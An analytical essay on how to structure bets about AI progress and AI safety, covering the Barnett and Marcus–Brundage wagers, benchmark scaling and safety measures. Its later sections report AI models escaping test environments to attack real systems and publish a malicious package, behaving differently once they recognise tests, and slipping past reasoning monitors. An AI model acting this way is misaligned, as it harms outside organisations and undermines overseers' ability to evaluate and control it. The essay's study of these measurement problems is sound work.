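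Barnett and Besiroglu offered even money for 1 January 2026, and 3 to 1 in their own favour for 1 January 2030. A reader called Tomás B. took the first bet at $500 a side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the second, risking $1,500 to win $500, which makes sense only for someone who thinks there is at least a 75 per cent chance that two or more milestones will be met by 2030. Barnett wrote at the time that he expected to lose the 2030 bet, but he took it because he needed only a one-in-four chance of winning to break even.

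Some readers objected that the bet didn't contradict the post it answered. Someone who saw a 30 per cent chance of danger soon could consistently decline both versions, which required probabilities of 50 and 75 per cent. Barnett and Besiroglu replied that the milestones fell well short of dangerous AI, so anyone worried about the danger should think them much more likely than 30 per cent. Their reply is reasonable, but it means the bet tests a weaker claim, and nobody had said how much weaker.

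In mid-2022 a Google model scored much higher on MATH than earlier models had, and Barnett downloaded the problems and read through them. Some were so simple that ordinary algebra software could solve them. The earlier record of 6.9 per cent, which had made the test look very hard, came from GPT-2, an old and small model, because the people who set the record hadn't trained anything larger on the problems. Barnett lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50 per cent for 2026 and 25 per cent for 2030. He conceded both bets on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, though he thought he hadn't lost yet but very probably would. Besiroglu conceded that December.

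He was right to pay, because models had reached two of the milestones, which was enough. They had passed 90 per cent on MATH well before the first payoff date, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the olympiad gold of July 2025 as a settled hit. The MMLU and APPS milestones also seem to have been met, while the robot and Tesla milestones were still unmet in 2025. The computing milestone depends on what a company would have paid to rent its hardware, which outsiders can only estimate.

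Losing the bet changed Barnett's view of AI's test performance more than his view of its effect on the world. Over about two years, his median date for an AI that does very well on college exams moved from roughly 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI that radically transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047. He saw "a huge gap" between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy. He had chosen benchmarks because people with very different views of the later stages of AI progress could all expect AI to do well on them first. That made the bet easier to agree on, but it also meant the result could provide little evidence about those later stages.

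### Ten tasks, eight needed

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, made a more demanding bet on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus picks. These stakes imply a 91 per cent probability (20,000 ÷ 22,000) that AI will meet the eight-task threshold.

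They describe four of the tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the best people can do:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists, and know when to laugh
- answer questions about the characters and conflicts in a new novel
- write biographies and obituaries up to the standard of the *New York Times*, with nothing invented
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
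- write persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases
- build over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a layperson's description
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human involvement. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. A panel of judges acceptable to both will decide, with wide discretion, and can take months to do so. A task counts if it was feasible at modest cost, even if no company bothered to do it. The bettors suggest $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort as a modest cost. After a mathematician questioned the proof task, the bettors narrowed it to papers that rely on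 results already in computer-checkable libraries, and required success on 20 out of 20.

Even if AI managed all six of the easier tasks, Brundage would still need two of the last four. In January 2025, 54 people answering *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on the forecasting site Metaculus gave Brundage a 17 per cent chance. At that probability, he would lose about $16,000 on average (0.17 × $2,000 − 0.83 × $20,000). However, both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. Brundage therefore risks mainly his reputation, and the odds are weaker evidence of his confidence than they appear to be. Marcus's beliefs are even harder to infer from the odds, and the published terms include a warning against trying.

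According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus also forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. On 2 September 2026, Marcus (2026) put the number solved at "approximately zero" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. Less than a week later, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof. Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics. If the judges count mathematics as science, zero now looks too low. The proof-translation task also looks close to being solved, though translating twenty papers by other people is different from producing a checked version of one's own proof.

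Results on the easier tasks depend heavily on how strictly the judges read words like "reliably" and "without". A model that writes nine sound obituaries and invents a fact in the tenth may still fail. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests how wide the gap between succeeding sometimes and succeeding reliably can be in software. It forecasts that at the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on some programming jobs that would take a person years or decades, provided the work is easy to check and needs few new ideas. For 90 per cent reliability, the forecast drops to jobs of hours or days. Brundage's most likely route to eight tasks is now probably the science and proof tasks plus all six of the easier ones. If one of those six fails, he will need the Pulitzer or Oscar task, and the bet will depend on the judges' taste.

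### Counting milestones

A bet on how many milestones AI will reach depends on how hard the deciding milestone is. Barnett and Besiroglu lost as soon as AI reached the second-easiest of their seven milestones. Brundage needs AI to reach the third-hardest of ten to win. Two bets on the same list could therefore be very different if they require different counts.

Suppose each of the seven milestones had a 20 per cent chance of happening by 2026. If they were independent, the chance of at least two would be 42 per cent, so someone who thought every milestone unlikely would still have had only a slight edge betting against them at even money. If the milestones always arrived together, the chance would be 20 per cent. Correlation can instead raise the chance when a bet requires most of the tasks to be achieved. With an 80 per cent chance on each of ten tasks, the chance of at least eight is 68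 per cent if the tasks are independent and 80 per cent if they arrive together. Brundage's odds would be fair for independent tasks if each had a chance of about 89 per cent.

Counting milestones has practical advantages over averaging scores. An item that improves far more than the others still counts only once. A milestone stays passed after people stop using the test, and judges can count achievements that have no score, such as a good novel. But a count discards most of the data. A model at 89.9 per cent on MATH would have counted for nothing, and one at 90.1 per cent would have counted as a full milestone. Averaging avoids this problem, but it requires scores on scales that can sensibly be added together.

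### The measures available in late 2026

A single benchmark is the simplest candidate, since its score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right. But benchmarks can reach *saturation*, when scores are so near the maximum that they no longer separate better models from worse. Todd reports that the best score on FrontierMath rose from 40.7 per cent at the end of 2025 to 94 per cent by September 2026. He had forecast 32 per cent for the end of 2026, and had been more bullish than most. The second version of CritPt, a physics benchmark, was partly saturated at launch. Seven leading models solved 30 of its 70 questions in all five attempts, and Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, scores only the remaining 40.

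The *time horizon*, from the testing organisation METR, is a measure without a maximum. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is:

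Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is how long a person takes, *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon, the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

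METR's time horizon is the available measure most like a metal price, because it has a true zero and can double from any level, but it is very noisy at high values. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and had often guessed how long they would take humans. Under the metals formula, with a $1,000 stake and a start at five hours, the side betting on progress would receive $1,400 at the central estimate, $60 at the bottom of the interval and $12,200 at the top.

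Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) warned that METR's tasks might not measure much beyond eight hours, and models reached that range within months. METR has since revised the task set twice. In January 2026, it cut its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent (METR, 2026). A bettor who started from GPT-5's old figure and finished on the new scale would have counted that 55 per cent revision as progress. The November 2026 update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents the update, says that these capabilities are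 also getting harder to measure. METR has limited staff and warns that it may measure a model late or skip it.

A bet on how fast the time horizon doubles would be safer than a bet on its length. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that different treatments of the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. A systematic error in those times, as large as differences between individual people could plausibly cause, would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even so, some doublings may be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to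 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

Bettors could use an existing composite index as their basket. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests, with a quarter of the weight each on office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Most of the tests give a percentage, but one, AA-Briefcase, gives an Elo rating, which is calculated from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* converts that rating to a fraction by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1,812 becomes 0.656, and at a weight of 15 per cent it adds 9.8 points to the model's index. AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge the comparisons, and Artificial Analysis replaces these judges from time to time.

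The index went through nine versions in 2026, counting small ones, and no test from the January version remained unchanged in November. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a science exam, as saturated, explaining that it wanted the index to stay relevant and useful to its users. Those users want to choose among the models on sale this month. A bettor needs to compare this year's best model with one from several years ago, and a test that no longer helps users choose may be essential for that comparison. The October revision also widened the gap between the leading model and the best open-weights model (one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or plans to) from 3 points to 12, so the choice of tests could have decided a bet on that gap. Alongside this version, the company launched a separate Progress Index meant for comparisons over time, which would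 suit a bet better if it stays stable.

Epoch AI also puts many benchmarks on one scale, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is intended for comparing models over time. Indexes of this kind estimate a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, so that:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

The number *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both, and a harder benchmark can replace a saturated one without breaking the series. But the zero on this scale is a convention, as it is for IQ, so the ratio between two scores depends on where zero is set. A rise from 130 to 150 is a ratio of 1.15. If 100 is subtracted from every score, the models are unchanged, but the same rise becomes 30 to 50, a ratio of 1.67. A bet on such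 an index should therefore use differences in points. The bettors should also save a copy of the data and the method, because new results can shift old estimates.

### Why the metals formula misbehaves on test scores

The metals formula averages the ratios of final to starting values. A rise from 8 to 74 per cent multiplies a score by 9.3, while a rise from 50 to 90 per cent multiplies it by only 1.8, even though the second cuts the error rate from 50 to 10 per cent. In an equal-weight average, the first test dominates the second merely because it started low.

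*Log-odds* are a better scale. The odds of a right answer are the share right divided by the share wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. For a score that goes from *s*₀ to *s*₁:

Gain = ln(*s*₁ ÷ (1 − *s*₁)) − ln(*s*₀ ÷ (1 − *s*₀))

The two rises now count as 3.5 and 2.2. Todd reached a similar conclusion after making forecasts that were too low, some of which he blames on not seeing that a jump from 2 to 4 per cent is as large as one from 10 to 20.

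Four of the benchmarks from the AI Digest's 2025 forecasting survey show how much the scale matters:

| Benchmark | Change during 2025 | Ratio | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55% to 80.9% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Cybench | 35% to 82% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% to 72.6% | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| FrontierMath | 2% to 40.7% | 20.4 | 3.5 |
| Average | | 6.8 | 2.2 |

With ratios, FrontierMath accounts for 84 per cent of the basket's rise, so the other three tests contribute little. With log-odds, it accounts for 39 per cent. The ratio is also very sensitive to the base date. If the base is instead the higher FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Verified scores that o3 set soon after the survey opened, the average ratio is 2.0, and a $1,000 bet on the metals formula pays about $1,030 instead of $5,780. The log-odds average also falls, from 2.2 to 1.4, but some fall is expected because a model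 had improved between the two dates.

The ratio also misleads as scores rise. FrontierMath's climb from 40.7 to 94 per cent in the first nine months of 2026 is a ratio of only 2.3, which makes progress appear to have collapsed since 2025. The log-odds gain is 3.1, nearly as much as in the whole of the previous year. A ratio bet that starts at 74 per cent can show a rise of at most 35 per cent, so the side betting on progress could win only a little, while the other side could lose almost everything.

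Log-odds exaggerate small changes near 0 and 100 per cent, where they tend to minus and plus infinity. On a test of 1,000 questions, moving from 998 right to 999 counts as much as moving from 50 to 67 per cent, and a single mistake in the answer key could cause that change. Bettors could treat anything above 95 per cent as 95, and anything below 5 as 5. Before doing so, they should correct for lucky guesses. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25 per cent, a score of 80 corresponds to knowing about 73 per cent of the answers.

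The two sides also need to agree on weights. Simon and Ehrlich put $200 on each metal, which made sense because no metal was more relevant than another. Weighting AI tests equally would favour the kinds of work that have the most tests. It would be better to divide the weight first among kinds of work, as Artificial Analysis does, and then among the tests of each kind. This still requires a judgement about which kinds of work matter most to the dispute. Someone worried about AI speeding up AI research would want more weight on coding and experiments, while a sceptic might want more on work that cannot be checked automatically.

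### Correlated items, leaked questions and training for the test

AI test scores tend to rise together, so a basket of them protects less against accidents than five metals did. If every pair of *n* items has correlation *r*, their average is only as steady as that of this many independent items:

Effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Nine tests with a correlation of 0.8 between them provide about as much information as 1.2 independent tests. With a correlation of 0.2, they would provide as much as 3.5. The true correlation for AI tests will depend on the period and the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis launched its October version, six different models each led at least one of its nine tests, so the tests don't all measure the same thing. Even so, a tenth test would add little if it were another coding test. A test on a very different kind of task would add more. For example,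 METR (2026) notes that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

A model can also score well by recall if test questions and answers leak into its training data. Barnett and Besiroglu excluded such results in their terms, but outsiders can seldom inspect the training data. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used benchmark scores to adjust the price of AI services for quality, then recalculated without the benchmarks flagged as contaminated. The ranking of the models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. But the full price index had been falling by 0.73 log points a year, roughly a halving, and removing the flagged benchmarks changed that rate by 0.49. A bet on which company has the best model could therefore survive some leaks, but a bet like Simon and Ehrlich's pays according to the size of a change, which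 leaks can distort badly even when the rankings barely move.

Tests with private questions or answers are harder to game, which is partly why Artificial Analysis now gives them 60 per cent of the weight in its index. But bettors who use such tests have to trust whoever holds the private material, whereas Simon and Ehrlich could look up copper prices in public records.

Keeping questions secret doesn't stop developers from training for the same kind of task. Tin miners in the 1980s weren't trying to help Simon win his bet, but AI companies have good commercial reasons to raise prominent scores, whether or not anyone is betting. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive, but that how to do it is much clearer than how to create meaningful tests at the frontier. Reinforcement learning, the training method behind much recent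 progress in coding and mathematics, works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Those tasks are also the easiest to put in a benchmark, so a basket of automatically graded tests will tend to overstate progress on everything else. METR's November update offers some evidence of this. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

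This gives a sceptic only limited support, because training that raises a score can also produce the ability the score was meant to measure. Todd had expected a larger gap between hard mathematics problems with known answers and original discoveries, and gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a problem like Navier–Stokes by the end of 2027. But models saturated FrontierMath and solved the open problems in the same year, so rising test scores were a reasonable sign of growing ability, at least in mathematics.

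### Who should choose the basket?

Ehrlich chose the metals, which protected Simon from a charge of rigging the bet but didn't make the metals a measure of what Ehrlich cared about. The AI bets reversed the roles, with Barnett, Besiroglu and Marcus supplying the items that would prove them wrong. This protects the other side from a sceptic who dismisses each achievement after it happens, but it also lets the sceptic set the bar out of reach. Barnett and Besiroglu mistakenly set it too low, because they hadn't looked closely at the tests they chose.

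Using a neutral index to choose the items removes the suspicion of rigging but adds a third party with other customers. Alternatively, one side could write the basket and threshold and the other could choose which way to bet. The side writing the terms then has a reason to set the threshold where the outcome seems evenly balanced. This makes the odds fair but, like Ehrlich's free choice of metals, doesn't make the items relevant. For example, one of Barnett's readers pointed out that an AI might rule every country and still be unable to wash dishes.

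For the basket to be relevant, the two sides must also agree on what each would conclude from the result. Marcus and Brundage wrote part of this down. Both accept that completing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general, so Marcus can't later dismiss the list as minor without contradicting himself. Their agreement doesn't cover danger, and both say that rapid progress worries them. In a bet between the concerned and sceptical sides, each could nominate half the items and state beforehand how much a high or low index would change its estimate of the probability of catastrophe. If both expected hardly any change, as the 2023 study of cruxes suggests they might for many near-term abilities, they would know before staking any money that they needed different items.

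## Can AI safety be measured well enough to bet on?

In May 1995 Simon tried to repeat his success by challenging environmentalists in the *San Francisco Chronicle* to bet on whether "any trend pertaining to material human welfare" would get worse. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider replied in the same newspaper three days later. According to The Scientist's *Notebook*, they offered to bet $1,000 on each of 15 trends worsening over ten years. Simon refused. His reasons matter for AI because people who want to bet on safety face the same choice of what to measure.

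### The bet that Simon refused

Five of the trends concerned air and climate, including temperature and atmospheric carbon dioxide. Seven concerned land, food, forests and wildlife, such as cropland and ocean fish catch per person. The other three were deaths from AIDS, male fertility, and the wealth gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity.

Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again?*, worked out who would have won the bets. Bryan Caplan's *Truth Serum* quotes their tally for the ten years to 2004, in which Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. At $1,000 per bet, Simon would have lost a net $10,000. When the researchers extended the period to the latest data they had, Ehrlich and Schneider's lead narrowed to nine to three, with three still uncertain and two more trends moving in Simon's favour. AIDS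 deaths, for instance, rose as Ehrlich and Schneider had forecast and then fell steeply.

Some of the fifteen bets involved quantities that were hard to measure. Specialists don't record "fertile cropland", for example, so the researchers had no data series to consult. They gave that bet to Ehrlich and Schneider anyway, reasoning that the population had grown so much that land per person must have fallen. For some other bets, they used substitute data and marked its quality as problematic.

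Simon explained his refusal with a comparison to the Olympics. He was offering to bet that the athletes' performances would improve, he said, while his opponents wanted to bet on the condition of the track, the weather or the officials. The economist Jason Collins, in *The Simon-Ehrlich bet*, calls this a step back from the challenge in the *Chronicle*. It was, but the comparison fits much of the list. Carbon dioxide, for example, matters because of what it may do later, not because its presence in the air hurts anyone. Ehrlich and Schneider themselves justified the bet on temperature this way, according to *The Simon-Ehrlich Rematch*, by saying that rapid warming could bring more droughts and floods.

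Other items could get worse because people were getting richer. Caplan points out that wealthy people burn hardly any firewood, and fish farms can more than replace a shrinking ocean catch. That explanation doesn't apply to AIDS deaths, which are a harm by anyone's definition. Simon's own preferred measures included mortality, and he would have lost the bet on AIDS deaths in 2004.

Simon's second objection was that pollution tends to grow as a poor country develops and then shrink once people can afford to clean it up, so a ten-year bet may cover only the years of growth. The longer tally partly supports this. His third was that government policy affected many of the trends, whereas his theory was about what people achieve in free markets. This seems the weakest of the three, because governments also affect life expectancy, and Simon was happy to bet on that.

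Simon would have done well on the measures he preferred. Life expectancy, which stood at 66.1 years in 1994, was 2.6 years higher by 2004 and 6.5 years higher by 2018. Food supply per person grew, and so did fish consumption once farmed fish were included. Only skin cancer went slightly against him. Desrochers and colleagues conclude that events largely validated Simon's optimism. That conclusion holds for how people have fared so far. But each side would have won comfortably on the list it wrote, and neither list tested the other side's main claim. A longer life in 2018 doesn't show that carbon dioxide will do no damage in 2060. Almost everyone in 1995 expected carbon dioxide to keep rising, so Simon could have lost $1,000 on it without giving an onlooker any reason to change their mind.

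### Conditions and harms

Here, a *harm* is damage that has already happened, and a *condition* is a circumstance that may make harm more likely. In AI safety, stolen money or an injured patient is a harm. A model's tendency to deceive its users and a gap in a company's monitoring are conditions.

Sceptics, like Simon, have reason to prefer bets on harms. If a model misbehaves in a staged test and nobody gets hurt, they can say the test shows only a condition, not a harm. People who are more concerned about AI have Ehrlich's reason to bet on conditions, because they expect the worst harm to arrive late and all at once, when a record of it would be useless. Near misses, such as a model breaking into a company's computers but doing little damage, fall between conditions and harms. Most of the recent evidence is of this kind.

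### Counts of incidents

The simplest safety measure is a count of incidents. The public AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from the news, of events in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. Companies and government testers also publish incidents they have found. If the count rises, the concerned side will see growing danger, but a sceptic can reply that more people are using AI or looking for incidents.

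The second reply is often right, because what anyone can count is:

Recorded incidents = actual incidents × share detected

Suppose the actual number of AI incidents falls from 1,000 to 500 in a year, while the share that investigators detect rises from 10 to 40 per cent. The recorded number would double, from 100 to 200, even though safety had improved.

Software flaws show how large this effect can be. By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI tools that find flaws. Most of those flaws were presumably in the software already, and finding them is the first step to fixing them. A bet that used the count as a measure of danger would have paid the concerned side for what may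 be an improvement.

The example doesn't fully support the sceptic either. Attackers exploited about 1.4 per cent of the recorded flaws, much the same share as before. Because the number of recorded flaws doubled, the number exploited, which is much closer to a measure of harm, roughly doubled too. At 1.4 per cent, 50,000 recorded flaws would include 700 exploited ones, and 100,000 would include 1,400.

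The count of incidents involving AI models depends even more on who is searching. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and urged other laboratories to search their own records. In each of the three incidents, a Claude model was taking a hacking test that was supposed to be offline. Someone had misconfigured the test environment, and the model reached the internet and broke into real organisations' systems.

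Anthropic's later alignment assessment describes how the count changed. The first search used AI agents to examine about 141,000 transcripts but missed some that it should have included. Staff came across these in August while collecting material for METR and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, using a filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A bet that settled on 1 August would have used a count of three, although at least four incidents had already happened by then.

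Even the count of four incidents depends on what is counted. One incident consisted of four runs of the same test, so counting runs gives seven. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The count also leaves out a case that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access in that case.

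Bettors would also have to agree on what kind of event to count. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After further study, the company called them misalignment, meaning that the models' own behaviour was at fault. Researchers had edited points in the Mythos 5 transcript to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet. The model became more willing to mention possible harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

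The company's public position moved in the same direction. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by the campaigner Nathan Calvin that Anthropic had told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later backed away from that explanation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. A contract that counted "misalignment incidents" by the developer's own label would have recorded zero in July and four in September.

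Developers therefore have a lot of control over the number. A company that searches 481 million transcripts and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), on criminals and others who tried to use Claude, consists of case studies that the company selected, so counting them would mostly measure what it chose to publish. Searches may also be weakest where they matter most. In a trial, Anthropic's new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, caught the other main incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model claimed to be in a simulation and the monitor also treated this as true.

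### Rates of misbehaviour in tests

Laboratory tests avoid some of these problems because the tester knows how many chances the model had to misbehave. They measure the share of attempts in which a model does something forbidden in a staged situation. AI companies produce most of these figures, and outside groups produce some.

After the incidents, Anthropic built a hacking exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the systems it was allowed to touch. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved about 30 per cent of the time. The rate fell by 2.2 in log-odds, the scale that suits test scores best. That is as large as the average gain on four capability benchmarks in all of 2025. A sceptic who thinks developers fix problems as they appear could fairly count this fall as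 a success.

The size of the success is harder to judge. The absolute level means little, because a tester can raise or lower it by making the temptation stronger or weaker. Only the change on a fixed test is informative, and developers can train against a test once they know about it. Anthropic now runs exercises like this one before it releases a model, which is sensible but makes them less useful for a bet. The company also found that extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had held back from training, and such results deserve more weight.

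Tests also miss problems that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation.

Rare behaviour poses a statistical problem as well. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent attempts, then with 95 per cent confidence:

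Highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

A model that never misbehaves in 300 attempts could still have a true misbehaviour rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, a model doing a million comparable tasks a day would misbehave about 10,000 times daily.

The more serious difficulty is that models sometimes notice that they are taking a test, and may then behave differently. Let *a* be the share of tests that a model recognises, *m*₁ its rate of misbehaviour when it recognises the test, and *m*₂ its rate when it does not. Then:

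Measured rate = *a* × *m*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *m*₂

Suppose a model misbehaves 2 per cent of the time when it recognises a test and 20 per cent otherwise. If models come to recognise 80 per cent of tests instead of 10, the measured rate of misbehaviour drops from 18.2 to 5.6 per cent. The sceptical side would win the bet, although the models behave as before whenever they think the situation is real.

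METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was that the alignment test results might be weaker evidence than they appeared, because the model could tell it was being tested. Anthropic lists the same possibility among the limitations of its risk assessment.

Test awareness can also make a model behave worse in a test than it would in reality. Someone who believes a situation is staged may do things they would never do to real people, and Mythos 5 attacked real systems while repeatedly writing that they were simulated. In the rebuilt exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. In a real setting they might behave better, or they might wrongly conclude that it was simulated too. So a bettor can't correct for test awareness by adding a few points to the measured rate,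 because it isn't known whether the rate should be raised or lowered.

The two sides would interpret the same change in the measure differently. A rise would worry the concerned side, but a sceptic could attribute it to an artificial scenario. If the measure fell, the sceptic would see engineering that works, while the concerned side would see training for the test or better concealment. If either side would dismiss a result that went against it, onlookers would learn nothing from the bet about who was right.

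### Risk levels that companies set

Some companies rate the danger of their own models, and bettors can use those ratings to settle bets. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the rating rose from "very low" in February to "low".

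The company attaches no agreed probability to these words, so outsiders can't tell whether the risk rose by a tenth or tenfold. The definitions also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes changes since the previous report to its thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A bettor who expected the rating on automated research to rise might have lost because the threshold had changed. In 2025, OpenAI dropped a risk category that people had open forecasts on.

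A level can also turn out to have been wrong when it was published. Anthropic uses filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In August 2026 it disclosed that the classifiers had not been running on a large body of chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, reports that the company then retroactively revised its February rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon. A bet settled on the February rating would have paid the wrong side, and the error would have emerged six months later.

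According to the same summary, Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in it than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated. A one-word rating can't show such a drop in confidence.

Anthropic chooses the definitions, gathers the evidence and decides when to publish, and it has incentives in both directions. Mowshowitz notes that it has filed to sell shares to the public, and few companies in that position want to announce that their product has become more dangerous. But Anthropic has also called for a coordinated slowing of frontier AI development, and a higher rating would support that case. A sceptic could therefore dismiss a rise as advocacy, and a concerned person could dismiss a fall as marketing, without either being obviously unreasonable.

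### Outside reviews

An independent reviewer seems to solve this, and METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came first, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covered the February 2026 report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) both covered the August report.

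| Report and subject | METR's view of the risk | Reason or reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025, sabotage | Very low | Partly because the models' capabilities were limited |
| February 2026, automated research | Very low | Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion |
| August 2026, misalignment | Low | Mainly because capabilities were limited; a higher risk might have gone undetected |
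| August 2026, automated research | Low | The models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

Someone who bet on METR's verdict would have seen it move only from "very low" to "low" in a year. The reservations changed much more. By October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues considered the report's evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They agreed that the risk was low mostly because the models could not yet cause a catastrophe, and gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training.

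A low reading may therefore reflect weakness, and a simple breakdown shows why this matters to a bettor:

Risk = chance the model is able × chance it tries if able × chance the safeguards fail

If the three probabilities are 2, 20 and 50 per cent, the risk is 0.2 per cent. Suppose that a few years later the model is far more capable, and the figures are 50, 4 and 20 per cent. The risk has doubled to 0.4 per cent, even though alignment has improved fivefold and the safeguards fail less than half as often. A sceptic who predicted that developers would keep fixing problems would be right about the fixes but still lose a bet on the overall risk. If capabilities stalled instead, the risk might stay low for years with no progress on alignment, and the sceptic would win for a reason unrelated to safety work.

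METR's independence also has limits. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the text, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. METR had much wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so losing bettors would have to trust its verdict without seeing the evidence themselves.

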